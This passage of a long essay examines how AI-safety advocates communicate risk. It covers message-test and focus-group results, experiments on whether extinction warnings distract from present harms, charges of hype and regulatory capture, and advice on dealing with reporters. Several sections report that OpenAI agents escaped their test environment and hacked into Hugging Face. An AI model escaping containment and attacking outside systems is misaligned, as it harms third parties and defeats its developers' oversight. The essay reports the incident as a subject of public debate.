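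The third premise is that people engage with what touches them. Psychologists have found a "self-reference effect", in which people remember information better if they have related it to themselves, but remembering something is very different from writing to a legislator about it. Climate campaigners have spent years trying to make a distant danger feel local, with very inconsistent results. The premise also depends on reading "touches them" broadly. In the message test, people without children ranked the children theme second. The Seismic survey identified a group called World Guardians, about 31 million people across the five countries, who feel that their own jobs are fairly safe but worry about future generations, vote at high rates and sign petitions.

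Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that mortality avoidance or the self-reference effect works this way for AI. Of the three premises, the third seems the most plausible and the first the least. The case for starting from present harms could hold even if all three are false, provided people do respond better to messages about jobs and children.

### How the message test worked

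To find out, they used a polling method called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff:

1. They wrote 18 short messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.
2. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 people in the United States online. Each person saw four of the messages, which the survey picked at random, and chose the most compelling and the least compelling. The aim was to learn what would make people act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.
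3. Each person did this 15 times, with a fresh set of four each time.
4. The researchers weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote, gave every message a score and averaged the scores by theme.

Each person saw 15 sets of four messages, so each of the 18 messages appeared about three times per person and roughly 3,500 times across the whole sample. The simplest way to score a message is to take the number of times people chose it as best, subtract the number of times they chose it as worst, and divide by the number of showings. If people chose a message as best 1,200 times and as worst 600 times, it would score 600/3,500, or about +0.17, while a message people picked at random would score about zero. An advantage over asking for marks out of five is that people have to choose between the messages, whereas a polite respondent could give all 18 a four.

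Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. The three messages about children did about equally well, which makes that theme a safe choice for a campaigner. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. People tended to choose messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk came last. Jobs had a drawback as a theme, because people in focus groups cared a great deal about their work but rarely thought of it as a political matter, and often felt that it was up to them to retrain.

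The paper's summary says existential risk was the lowest-performing theme across all demographics. The detailed results show that it ranked worst or second-worst in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. *Messages, frames and messengers*, a climate communicator's 2026 proposal for a body that would train trusted speakers on AI, repeats the summary's stronger claim but cautions that the test comes from a single report arguing for one strategy.

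### Why a ranking is not a measure of persuasion

MaxDiff scores are relative. Each set of four produces one best and one worst pick, which cancel out under simple scoring, so some theme has to come last however good the messages are. Suppose that three messages, each shown to a separate group, would get 12%, 11% and 10% of people to sign a petition. If most readers can sense the difference, they will keep picking the first as best and the third as worst, and the third will score very badly. Yet a campaign that used the third would get only one-sixth fewer signatures than with the first. The ranking would be the same if none of the three got anyone to sign.

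The Seismic test had no control group and didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind or did anything. It recorded which messages people thought compelling, and people are unreliable judges of what persuades them. In the AI Impacts poll, the passage about music production was among the most compelling arguments and among the least effective at raising estimates of risk. The results also depend on wording. One mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", did so badly that it lowered the average for its whole theme, while the other two averaged about zero. With only three messages per theme, different messages about extinction might have placed higher. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, which describes an experiment with short stories about AI risk, argues that vividness affects how seriously people take the danger,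 and a writer can make an extinction warning vivid too.

The ranking also depends on which harms are included. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a preregistered randomised experiment that the British research group Social Change Lab ran in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults, who read about various AI harms. On its index of willingness to act, environmental damage scored 100, jobs 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The Seismic test had no environmental theme, which might have ranked above its winner.

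Two different methods in two countries have therefore put extinction last, which is the best evidence that it is a poor opening for the general public. The size of the gap is much less certain. The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the Lab scaled its index to the best performer. If so, a score of 14 doesn't mean a seventh of the effect. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that figure combines everyone in the experiment. In its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the Lab planned to compare eight conditions on actions such as signing a petition or joining a group. The signature rate in each condition would be far more useful to a campaigner than the index.

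The essay also offers some weaker evidence. It contrasts PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people to London in February 2026, with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town that collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. But signing a petition is much easier than going on a march, and the townspeople had a local opponent they could beat. The essay also claims, citing the Seismic Foundation's survey, that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, who draw on the same survey, describe that concern as steady at around 60%.

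The Seismic test is also a year old. When people compared those 18 messages in October 2025, their idea of an AI system escaping its developer's control came from films.

### Focus groups and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the sealed-off environment where the company was testing them and hacked into Hugging Face, whose site developers use to share AI models. The news came out while the American research firm Engagious was testing messages about AI risk on conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It used dial tests, in which people turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script, so researchers can see which passages win them over or lose them.

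Engagious held the first round of dial tests on 28 and 29 July and the second on 13 and 20 August. The first script used warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, as the reason to worry. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a plain account of what had happened at Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Claims that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible, even to conservatives.

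The script that worked had four stages. It began with current problems, including jobs, harm to children, privacy and the data centres that AI companies are building. The second stage used the Hugging Face story as an example of a problem just emerging. The third covered the future risks that people could use AI to cause a catastrophe or gain control over others, and that AI itself could threaten humanity. The script ended with six proposed rules. The Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks, companies would have to report worrying incidents and be able to switch off their AI in a crisis, and the US would tighten export controls on AI chips. States could pass their own safety laws if Congress did nothing, and citizens would have more say over data centres.

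Engagious had expected to need the first stage to earn the audience's trust before raising catastrophe, but it hadn't foreseen that it would also need a real incident. The psychological premises don't easily explain why the incident helped. A story about AI agents hacking a technology company doesn't make the end of humanity any less deadly, and it has little to do with the listener's own life. Another bias described in the Seismic paper explains the effect better. People judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind, and until that summer advocates had few good examples to offer. The break-in also affected people who already knew the arguments well, such as the LessWrong reader for whom it made AI risk feel real.

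Participants in the first round supported the six rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so an advocate who wants only those rules may not need to convince anyone of the risk of extinction. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and liked specific rules better than "more regulation". Some liberals expected companies to ignore the rules or the government to bungle them, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?"

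The message "AI is making people dumber" did poorly because users didn't think it was happening to them, while "AI is dehumanizing" did much better. A rival script about AI's benefits for health, food and the economy also did poorly, though that may only be because Engagious wrote it badly. But voters do seem unenthusiastic about such promises. In the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, the most popular positive statement about AI was one by Altman on scientific progress, and only 38% of American voters agreed with it.

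Focus groups can help explain why people react as they do, but they are a poor way to estimate how many people would react the same way. They are small, a confident speaker can sway the rest of the room, and participants are paying more attention to AI than voters usually do. Engagious doesn't report the number of participants or name its client, so readers can't tell whether the client had a stake in the result. It calls one script "pro-safety" and the other the "opposition". It also didn't randomly assign people to hear about executives or about Hugging Face, and it made several changes to the script between rounds, including adding an admission that AI risk sounds like Hollywood and dropping the line about people getting dumber. Given what participants said about the Hugging Face story, it probably did make the difference, but a randomised experiment with a few hundred people in each group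 would be a much better test.

### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

People who campaign against present harms object that extinction warnings draw attention away from damage AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar* describes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered randomised experiments with 10,800 people. Studies 1 and 3 used American participants (3,000 and 4,800), and Study 2 split 3,000 evenly between the United States and the United Kingdom. One group read five headlines with opening paragraphs about existential threats from AI, another read five about immediate risks, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep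 the writing consistent, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

The table shows the difference in ratings, in scale points, between people who read about existential threats and the control group. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. With that many, three or four would pass the usual 5% test by luck even if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted P-value corrects for this, and values below 0.05 count as significant.

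| What people rated | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
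| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the last seven rows are positive, though only one of those is significant. If extinction warnings distracted people, all seven would be negative. The one negative row is a drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance and did not recur in Study 3. Study 3's figures give a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the effect on perceived impact, so a drop as large as Study 2's looks unlikely among Americans. However, half of Study 2's participants were British, and no later study tested British people. In every condition, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, which agrees with the Seismic survey.

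The experiments measured individual readers' responses a few minutes after they saw some headlines. Many critics use "distraction" to mean the diversion of institutions' money and time. A foundation has a fixed budget and a legislature has a limited number of days for hearings, so what goes to one danger can't go to another, even if every citizen worries about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes these two meanings and concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open the questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Answering those questions would take records of grants and hearings, and an estimate of how they would have differed without the warnings.

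Another version of the charge is that talk of extinction makes AI sound powerful, which brings in hype and investment and takes attention away from present problems. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) goes through this argument's premises and questions most of them. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT drew interest and investment into generative AI, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction. The paper grants that executives who resist regulation while offering to regulate themselves could draw attention away from current harms.

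The result suggests that mentioning extinction doesn't make an audience care less about deepfakes or lost jobs, so advocates have one less reason to avoid the subject.

### What the blunt camp replies

MIRI's staff would object to opening with jobs even if it won every message test. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone but tells a legislator that the problem is unemployment has misstated their reason for coming, and the legislator will then try to solve unemployment. Retraining schemes, more generous unemployment benefits or a tax on automation would all be reasonable answers to job losses, but a company could comply with all of them and still build superintelligence. This is a stronger version of Duleba's worry about compromise, because the advocates have left out their main concern before any bargaining starts. Soares's point about social cues also applies. A parents' group may feel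 used if it finds out that its ally was thinking about human extinction all along.

Trippenbach and colleagues concede much of the point about policy. They warn that campaigns on present harms could stall at age restrictions, parental controls or content warnings, which would calm the public without giving any regulator the power to deal with a more dangerous system. They also expect opponents to call such campaigns a moral panic. They answer that communicators must deliberately connect each present harm to broader rules. They don't say when the public should hear about extinction.

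The charge of dishonesty is fair against a campaign that never mentions extinction, but it is much weaker against the Engagious script, where listeners hear about jobs and children first and, a few minutes later, that AI itself could threaten humanity.

The remaining disagreement is about which policies would be enough. People who think testing, incident reports and an emergency switch would make AI reasonably safe can hope to win these measures from a public that is mostly thinking about its children. But those who want a worldwide halt because they think nothing less will do can't get one this way, since none of the six rules Engagious tested would stop anyone from building superintelligence. Even the more modest hope is unproven. In 2025 California passed a law on companion chatbots and another that makes frontier AI companies publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but these were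 separate bills, and the first didn't develop into the second. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* itself calls the overlap between the two kinds of rule its least proven claim.

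## The case against public alarm

Advocates want the public's attention, whether they warn first about extinction or about jobs. Some people who share their fear would rather avoid that attention and work with experts and officials. Other critics think the fear is exaggerated or serves the companies that sell AI, and many political opponents see the advocacy as a bid to control a valuable industry.

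### The case for quiet work

A technical rule that few voters have heard of can pass because no politician gains much by opposing it. Once the subject is famous, each party needs a position on it, and one party's enthusiasm gives the other a reason to object. In spring 2023, soon after the pause letter, *Keep Making AI Safety News* urged advocates to accept any media invitation and worry less about their exact words. One commenter replied that attention often does harm, citing the politicisation of global warming, and complained that the post didn't cover how the publicity might backfire.

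On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast on AI, the writer Jasmine Sun says the more technocratic people in AI safety were unsure whether to talk to the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders or the right-wing broadcaster Tucker Carlson, and whether a mass movement would be destructive.

Events in September 2026 lend some support to the case against public alarm. Four days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". It proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, having companies coordinate their pace of development, and eventually seeking an international agreement. President Trump dismissed the idea the next day. In the midterm campaign, Democrats attacked his administration for resisting regulation, according to a Washington Post story relayed by 凤凰网's *万斯称AI公司主动寻求监管像“特洛伊木马”，特朗普拒绝放缓AI发展* (2026).

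The issue did become political quickly, though not neatly along party lines. Soares went on Carlson's programme, and Sun credits Sanders with persuading much of the left that AI risk wasn't a "fake marketing tactic". AI safety advocates hadn't won over the White House in the quieter years either, and its advisers were already dismissing them in 2025. Votes in Congress would be better evidence. The objection gains support if votes on AI safety split by party more sharply than they did before September 2026, and more sharply than votes on technology bills that never drew much public attention. It loses support if AI safety bills keep drawing sponsors from both parties.

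### Predictions that fail

An advocate who attaches a date to a disaster risks being wrong in public. "We're two years away from something we could lose control over," Tegmark told a reporter in *the ai doomers are getting doomier* in August 2025. That month, OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people. David Sacks, then the Trump administration's AI czar, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the notion of imminent AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can do) "effectively proven wrong", as Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* recounts. Officials treated the forecasts as refuted after one disappointing product, although Tegmark's two years had barely begun and the dates in *AI 2027* hadn't arrived.

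Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wants society to work much harder on AI safety but thinks the popular AGI timelines are far too short. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he fears that nobody will listen when true AGI does arrive. *on january 1 2030 there will be no agi* adds that some well-known forecasters have already made AGI predictions that failed. The loss of credibility would be greatest if dangerous AI is decades away, because politicians who staked their reputations on early warnings would look foolish just as the danger became acute. But by then AI may have changed daily life so much that nobody thinks the early concern was silly.

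The public can only ever see a forecast of human extinction fail, since nobody would be left to see it come true. How much credibility a forecaster should lose when that happens depends on how confident they were. Suppose a listener gives equal credence to Hubinger, who puts the chance of extinction within ten years at about 10%, and to a sceptic who puts it at zero. If the ten years pass safely, then by Bayes' rule the listener's credence in Hubinger should fall only from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 1), or 47%. If he had said 90%, it should fall to 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or 9%. But few listeners will do this calculation, and many may remember only that he said everyone might die.

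Advocates reply that their case doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell told Obsolete that it "isn't about imminence", and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said that AGI would be a huge deal even if it were possible only within 30 years. The embarrassment of 2025 doesn't seem to have lasted. Sun says that people in the mainstream media had long dismissed safety talk as speculative, and that the Hugging Face break-in changed many of their minds. Advocates therefore have good reason to predict events that people can see in their lifetimes, such as AI agents escaping their developer's control.

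The two-year period in Tegmark's forecast ends in August 2027. If nothing like what he described has happened by then, researchers could remind a random half of a sample about the forecast, then ask everyone how much they trust a new warning. Lower trust among those reminded would confirm that a failed forecast reduces trust in later warnings.

### Whether warnings attract competitors

Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that people who spent years describing superintelligence as all-powerful inspired entrepreneurs to build it. He sees no reason to expect superintelligence soon, so he isn't a worried insider, but his history is the one that worried insiders discuss. He traces three companies back to the movement:

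- DeepMind's first investor, Peter Thiel, was a donor to the institute now called MIRI and met DeepMind's founder at one of its events. Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to AI safety, also invested early.
- Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference, months before they helped to found OpenAI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, gave OpenAI $30 million.
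- Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021, citing ideas about alignment. The company soon received $500 million from FTX, whose chief executive was a leading donor to the same movement.

Landau-Taylor says that in 2013 he asked leading figures, including the head of MIRI, whether their campaign might speed up the research they warned against. He says they agreed that it plausibly might.

The essay's outline of the movement's history seems to be right. A commenter who hosts PauseAI's meetings for new members objects to much of the essay in a LessWrong discussion of it, *the failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, but calls the history generally accurate. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

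It is much harder to say how much all this sped up the arrival of powerful AI. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017, and Google had its own reasons to pursue AI. Without OpenAI, another company might have built a similar chatbot somewhat later.

The history also weakens the case for quiet work, because Thiel, Tallinn and Musk came to the subject through conferences, donations and personal contacts, the channels that advocates of quiet work prefer. Warnings on television mostly reach people who couldn't found an AI company.

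Landau-Taylor's second claim is that governments will respond to talk of AI's immense power by developing it for the military. Marcus thinks something like this has happened. By his account, Amodei resisted the use of Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance and autonomous drones, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a contract with OpenAI instead. Marcus suggests that hype about AGI made Hegseth more aggressive, though only "perhaps in part". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes Trump's remark in September that "whoever wins AI wins". This fits the theory better, since Trump accepted that AI is powerful while dismissing the danger, but he could equally have learned of AI's power from the companies' own sales pitches.

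One commenter in the LessWrong discussion replies that a worried government could speed up safety research far more than AI development. The commenter estimates that the world spends about $0.1 billion a year on safety and $200 billion on making AI more capable. If a government added $10 billion to each, safety spending would grow about a hundredfold and capabilities spending by 5%. But Landau-Taylor argues that governments wouldn't split the money evenly. Budget requests and internal memos could partly test his theory. It gains support if officials justify military AI by citing the advocates' warnings, and loses support if they cite only what the products can do or what China is building.

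### The charge of hype

The best-known critics of warnings about human extinction from AI include the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*. They regard such warnings as unfounded, flattering to AI companies' products, or useful to those companies' interests. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that people who promise an AI paradise and people who predict an AI apocalypse both assume that the technology is on its way to enormous power. Bender and Gebru belong to the camp usually called AI ethics. According to *Obsolete*, its members favour regulation, think others have overstated the speed of progress, and often dismiss AGI as science fiction or a scam.

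Marcus argues that a warning can work as an advertisement. When supposedly independent experts say that chatbots will soon transform the world, investors conclude that the companies are worth a fortune, and the companies get free publicity. He also thinks the melodrama draws attention away from cybercrime and deepfake pornography, though Hoes and Gilardi did not find this effect in individual readers. In September 2026, Michael Burry, an investor famous for predicting the 2008 housing crash, made the same charge about the companies' own warnings. In Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*, he suggests that claims of danger provide useful "hype & puffery" before a company sells shares to the public.

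A warning can be good advertising and still be true, so the critics need separate evidence that it is unfounded. Some of their evidence is now out of date. In summer 2025, Marcus complained that language models couldn't reliably count letters or make legal chess moves, and that he could hardly find any domain where they acted without human intervention. A year later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, makes a narrower point in ModelTalk. He isn't surprised that a thousand copies of a persistent model went too far when given a very hard hacking task with their safeguards removed, but he calls the step from there to human extinction "a very, very big jump". The break-in showed that a leading company couldn't contain its agents, but not that such agents could kill everyone.

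Noahpinion, an economics blog, argues that executives who call for a slowdown must be sincere, because it would let upstart rivals catch up. Burry draws the opposite conclusion and says that slowing development helps the companies already in front. They disagree because they imagine different slowdowns. Rivals gain if only the leaders slow down, but the leaders keep their lead if everyone has to. Amodei proposed coordination across the industry, so it isn't clear whether the slowdown he wants would serve his financial interest. The charge of self-interest is weaker against people who have quit, such as Hinton and Coxon, and weaker still against MIRI, which has no AI product to sell.

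The companies' actions in 2026 are mixed evidence. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* notes that Anthropic had paused outside testing of its unreleased models' hacking abilities and had stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. But Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models in the same month as Amodei's essay, and as of TechRadar's mid-September article, none of his supporters had named a future model they would delay. A pause of a few weeks is a sacrifice, though a company might make it for the sake of its image.

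The Hugging Face break-in is harder to explain as marketing, because it gave customers a reason to distrust OpenAI and victims a reason to sue. Sacks thinks the break-in made restraint "simply good business", since customers want reliable products and a damaging cyberattack would expose the companies to huge claims. This motive is selfish, but the companies would have it only if their products really were dangerous.

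If a company held back a finished, profitable model while its competitors released theirs, that would be strong evidence against the critics' charge. Share offerings could provide another test, since misleading investors is illegal. The critics will have a good case if a company's prospectus leaves out a catastrophe that its chief executive describes on television, but not if the prospectus includes it in the same terms.

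### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the body meant to restrain it, or shapes the rules to keep competitors out. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) cites the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new trunk airlines in 40 years. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* cites the large Chicago meatpackers, who supported federal inspection and fought mainly over who would pay for it. Rules can favor large companies by imposing fixed costs. A compulsory $5 million audit would take 0.01% of revenue at a company with $50 billion in revenue, but half at a start-up with $10 million.

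Sacks has made this charge more persistently than anyone else in American politics. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reports that in May 2025 he called loss of control and mass unemployment legitimate worries but said Anthropic was hyping them in pursuit of "an agenda". That October he accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". By August 2026 he was calling a proposed body for testing models before release a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. On 13 September, when he was chairing the president's council of science advisers, he told Amodei and Altman to slow down if they wanted to and to stop asking for permission. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprints the post, which says that if they don't slow down on their own, "we'll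 know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I think this is becoming a panic."

President Trump went further, writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He also accused Amodei of pretending to be an angel and alleged a conspiracy against AI and data centres, as The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails* reports. Vice President Vance acknowledged that AI carries risks and wanted any regulation to be careful, but said that companies begging for rules felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". Beijing's Global Times made a similar charge, accusing Amodei of using "regulatory monopolies" to hold China back.

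Some opponents allege a plot as well as capture. Sacks suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). In *Follow the Power*, the partisan newsletter writer amuse reports that the Wall Street Journal published its story 18 minutes before Coxon posted, and that the first three people to share the post with comments were professional advocates. Amuse adds that a fund associated with Tallinn had recommended grants to the organisations of at least two of them, and that Tallinn had led Anthropic's first large funding round, but concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post.

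Employees who resign in protest often brief a newspaper first, and people who work on AI safety would naturally notice such a post quickly. The shared funding is a better reason for suspicion. It is relevant to Sacks's complaint that METR, the non-profit Amodei named as a suitable evaluator, is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". But the opponents have interests too. Dossier, another partisan newsletter, praises Jensen Huang for calling the fears "made up", and Huang's company, Nvidia, sells AI chips. PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) relies on Marc Andreessen's recollection that Biden officials told him not to fund AI start-ups. Andreessen is an investor, and he was paraphrasing a private meeting.

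Regulatory capture explains some demands much better than others. A large company might well benefit from compulsory audits or licences. But it is hard to see how Anthropic would benefit from Sanders's bill, which would ban superintelligence and, as Noahpinion describes it, imprison people who work on it for up to 20 years. The worldwide halt that MIRI wants would hurt the leading companies most.

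Sacks's test can't separate a sincere company from a cynical one. A cynical company would refuse to slow down alone because it wants rules that hurt its rivals, but a sincere one might also refuse because a less careful competitor would overtake it and the world would be no safer. The details of the rules a company supports would be better evidence of its motives. Townhall observes that Amodei's essay doesn't mention product liability, under which Anthropic would pay more if its products did more harm. If Anthropic and OpenAI lobbied for strict liability, or for evaluators chosen and paid by a public body, they would be asking for rules that bind them at least as tightly as they bind their rivals. If they supported a safety bill only until legislators exempted small companies from it, Sacks would have been right.

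## Whether and how to talk to journalists

An advocate who speaks publicly will eventually get a call from a reporter. Some advocates advise taking every call, some advise taking none, and others talk only to reporters they trust.

### The dispute over interviews

*Keep Making AI Safety News* advises advocates to accept every interview invitation because the news moves on quickly. Soon after the pause letter, a Fox News reporter asked about AI risk at a White House briefing, and the post argues that only a steady supply of interviews could hold that kind of attention. Its model is Pete Buttigieg, a small-city mayor who became a household name during the 2020 presidential primary by going on almost any programme that would have him. One success is weak evidence, because people tend to forget candidates who did the same and got nowhere.

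Katja Grace, who runs surveys of AI researchers, talks to reporters as much as possible, without much of an agenda. In *Talking to journalists* she estimates that she has spoken to maybe hundreds of them, and she recalls about two cases in which the coverage felt unfair or unfriendly. But she doesn't know why this policy works for her, so she hesitates to recommend it. Reporters may be kind to her because she seems cooperative, and the thought that one might lie about her doesn't trouble her much. When a New Yorker article called her "an oversharer", she considered it accurate, though someone else might have found it unfair.

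The opposite advice is common on the same forums. One commenter on *Some ideas for interacting with reporters* would treat reporters like the police and say "no comment" unless there is a very specific reason to talk. Stanford Law School's *How To [Not] Alienate Journalists* (2016) jokingly warns start-up founders, as American police warn suspects, that everything they say will be used against them. Some forum users report that journalists misquoted them in every interview they gave. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time, gives a less absolute warning that interviews are very risky for people without media training and practice.

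Refusing an interview rarely stops an article. A commenter on *Advice for journalists*, a post by the forecaster Nathan Young, points out that a reporter who can't reach one expert will usually find another. In a story about AI, the replacement might be a company's press officer. A single quotation can also change what an article is about. When CNN covered a suicide involving ChatGPT, an anonymous former OpenAI employee connected the death to the company's wider approach to safety.

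Young talks only to journalists he trusts, and he gives no quotations to anyone who won't take responsibility for the headline. Critics object that editors choose headlines, but he answers that reporters have an incentive to understate their influence over the choice. Another critic thinks Young's privacy standards would have prevented some valuable reporting, such as Kelsey Piper's account of her conversation with Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Readers of the post also discussed publishing a list of trustworthy and untrustworthy reporters. Its compilers could mislead people by leaving out a reporter's good work, though links to the articles and exact quotations would let people check the accusations.

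A critic of *Keep Making AI Safety News* would speak only to people with a basic respect for argument, because interviewers press guests to attack the AI companies or to endorse the most radical version of their own view. The critic says it takes effort to resist this while still making a good point. Advice against talking to journalists is sometimes meant to apply only to particular ones. In *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex*, the interviewer says that some friends had only meant to warn against Metz, a New York Times reporter whose article about that blog had angered many of its readers.

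Scientists in other fields have had better experiences with reporters than this debate suggests. In 2008 Hans Peter Peters and colleagues published a survey in *Science* of more than 1,300 epidemiologists and stem cell researchers in the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain and France. About nine in ten considered the risk of being misquoted an important drawback of talking to the media. Yet more than half were mostly pleased with their latest media appearance, and only about one in 20 was mostly dissatisfied. Their satisfaction doesn't necessarily mean the coverage was accurate, and explaining stem cells is easier than asking a government to halt an industry. The only evidence on AI safety advocates' experiences is anecdotal, from people recalling their best and worst interviews.

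The survey makes it hard to justify refusing every interview, at least for someone who speaks as an expert and has no secrets to keep. But it doesn't show that every invitation is worth accepting, and an advocate can learn a lot about a reporter in half an hour before deciding.

### Before the call

*How to Talk to Journalists*, a guide by a reporter who has covered AI for more than a year, first considers why someone is talking to a reporter. People who want coverage of their work, or whom a reporter has approached as experts, should nearly always speak on the record if they speak at all. Those who want to leak something, may hold privileged information, or have met a reporter at a party need to think harder. CEA advises against giving an interview on the spot. It recommends thanking the reporter and promptly offering another time, because the reporter may have a deadline that day. CEA also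 suggests that people ask what will happen if they decline. The article might never appear, or it might appear anyway and be less well informed.

A reporter's earlier articles are the best indication of what the interview will be like. A business reporter will ask about revenue and valuations, and a technology reporter about how the system works. According to the guide, reporters who break news are nosier than those who comment on it, but they are also better at handling sensitive information. A source may ask about the angle of the piece, who else the reporter is talking to, what the reporter has heard so far and when the article will come out. Few reporters will send all their questions in advance, though most can say which topics they have in mind. Some forum users also ask to make their own recording or to answer in writing, but reporters often lose interest when someone insists on written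 answers.

CEA compares an interview to giving a talk on stage and recommends rehearsing for it. The guide says there is very little to learn and tells readers to pick up the phone. Both have an interest in the answer, since reporters depend on people who pick up the phone and CEA has to deal with the consequences when a supporter embarrasses the movement.

### Agreeing terms

A source and a reporter can agree on what the reporter may publish and whose name will appear beside it. The usual terms are these:

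| Term | What the reporter may publish | How usage varies |
|---|---|---|
| On the record | Everything, with the source's name | Applies by default when the two have agreed nothing else |
| On background | The information, attributed to an agreed description such as "a former employee" | Some reporters quote the exact words, others only paraphrase |
| Not for attribution | The information, without the source's name | Many reporters treat it as another name for "on background" |
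| Off the record | Nothing from this conversation | Sources often say it when they mean "on background" |

Under "deep background", the article can't even mention the source's organisation. Because people use these terms differently, the guide recommends avoiding them and instead settling whether the article will name the source, how it will describe them if it doesn't, and whether the journalist will quote or paraphrase them.

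The reporter has to agree to the terms before the source says anything sensitive. The guide describes these agreements as a professional custom without legal force, which reporters keep because breaking them would ruin their reputation. In the United States, however, the agreements can sometimes be enforced in court. In 1991 the Supreme Court let a source sue two newspapers that had named him after their reporters promised not to.

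Suppose Ruth, who tests models at an AI company, takes a call from a reporter she has never met. He asks how the latest release went, and she says, "We dropped a week of testing to make the launch date." Then she adds, "That was off the record, by the way." The reporter never agreed to that, so by the usual rules he can print the sentence with her name. She can still ask him to attribute it to "an employee", and he may agree because he would like her to take his next call, but he doesn't have to.

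Ruth should have asked for that description first and waited for him to accept it. Even then, if only four people knew about the missing week, her manager would have few people to suspect. If they had agreed in time to speak off the record, the story might still have appeared in the paper, because the reporter could ask one of the other three why the company had cut the testing short and print the answer.

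The guide warns about bluffs like that last question. A reporter who needs to confirm a tip may ask *why* something happened to learn *whether* it happened. Reporters may also reword a question and ask it again a few minutes after the source has avoided it. The guide recommends openly refusing to answer rather than being evasive.

The guide says that a source can change the terms during a call whenever the reporter agrees. CEA warns that switching back and forth causes mistakes. It tells most people to assume that a reporter may use anything they say before, during or after the interview, which is the safer rule for a beginner.

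### Choosing what to say

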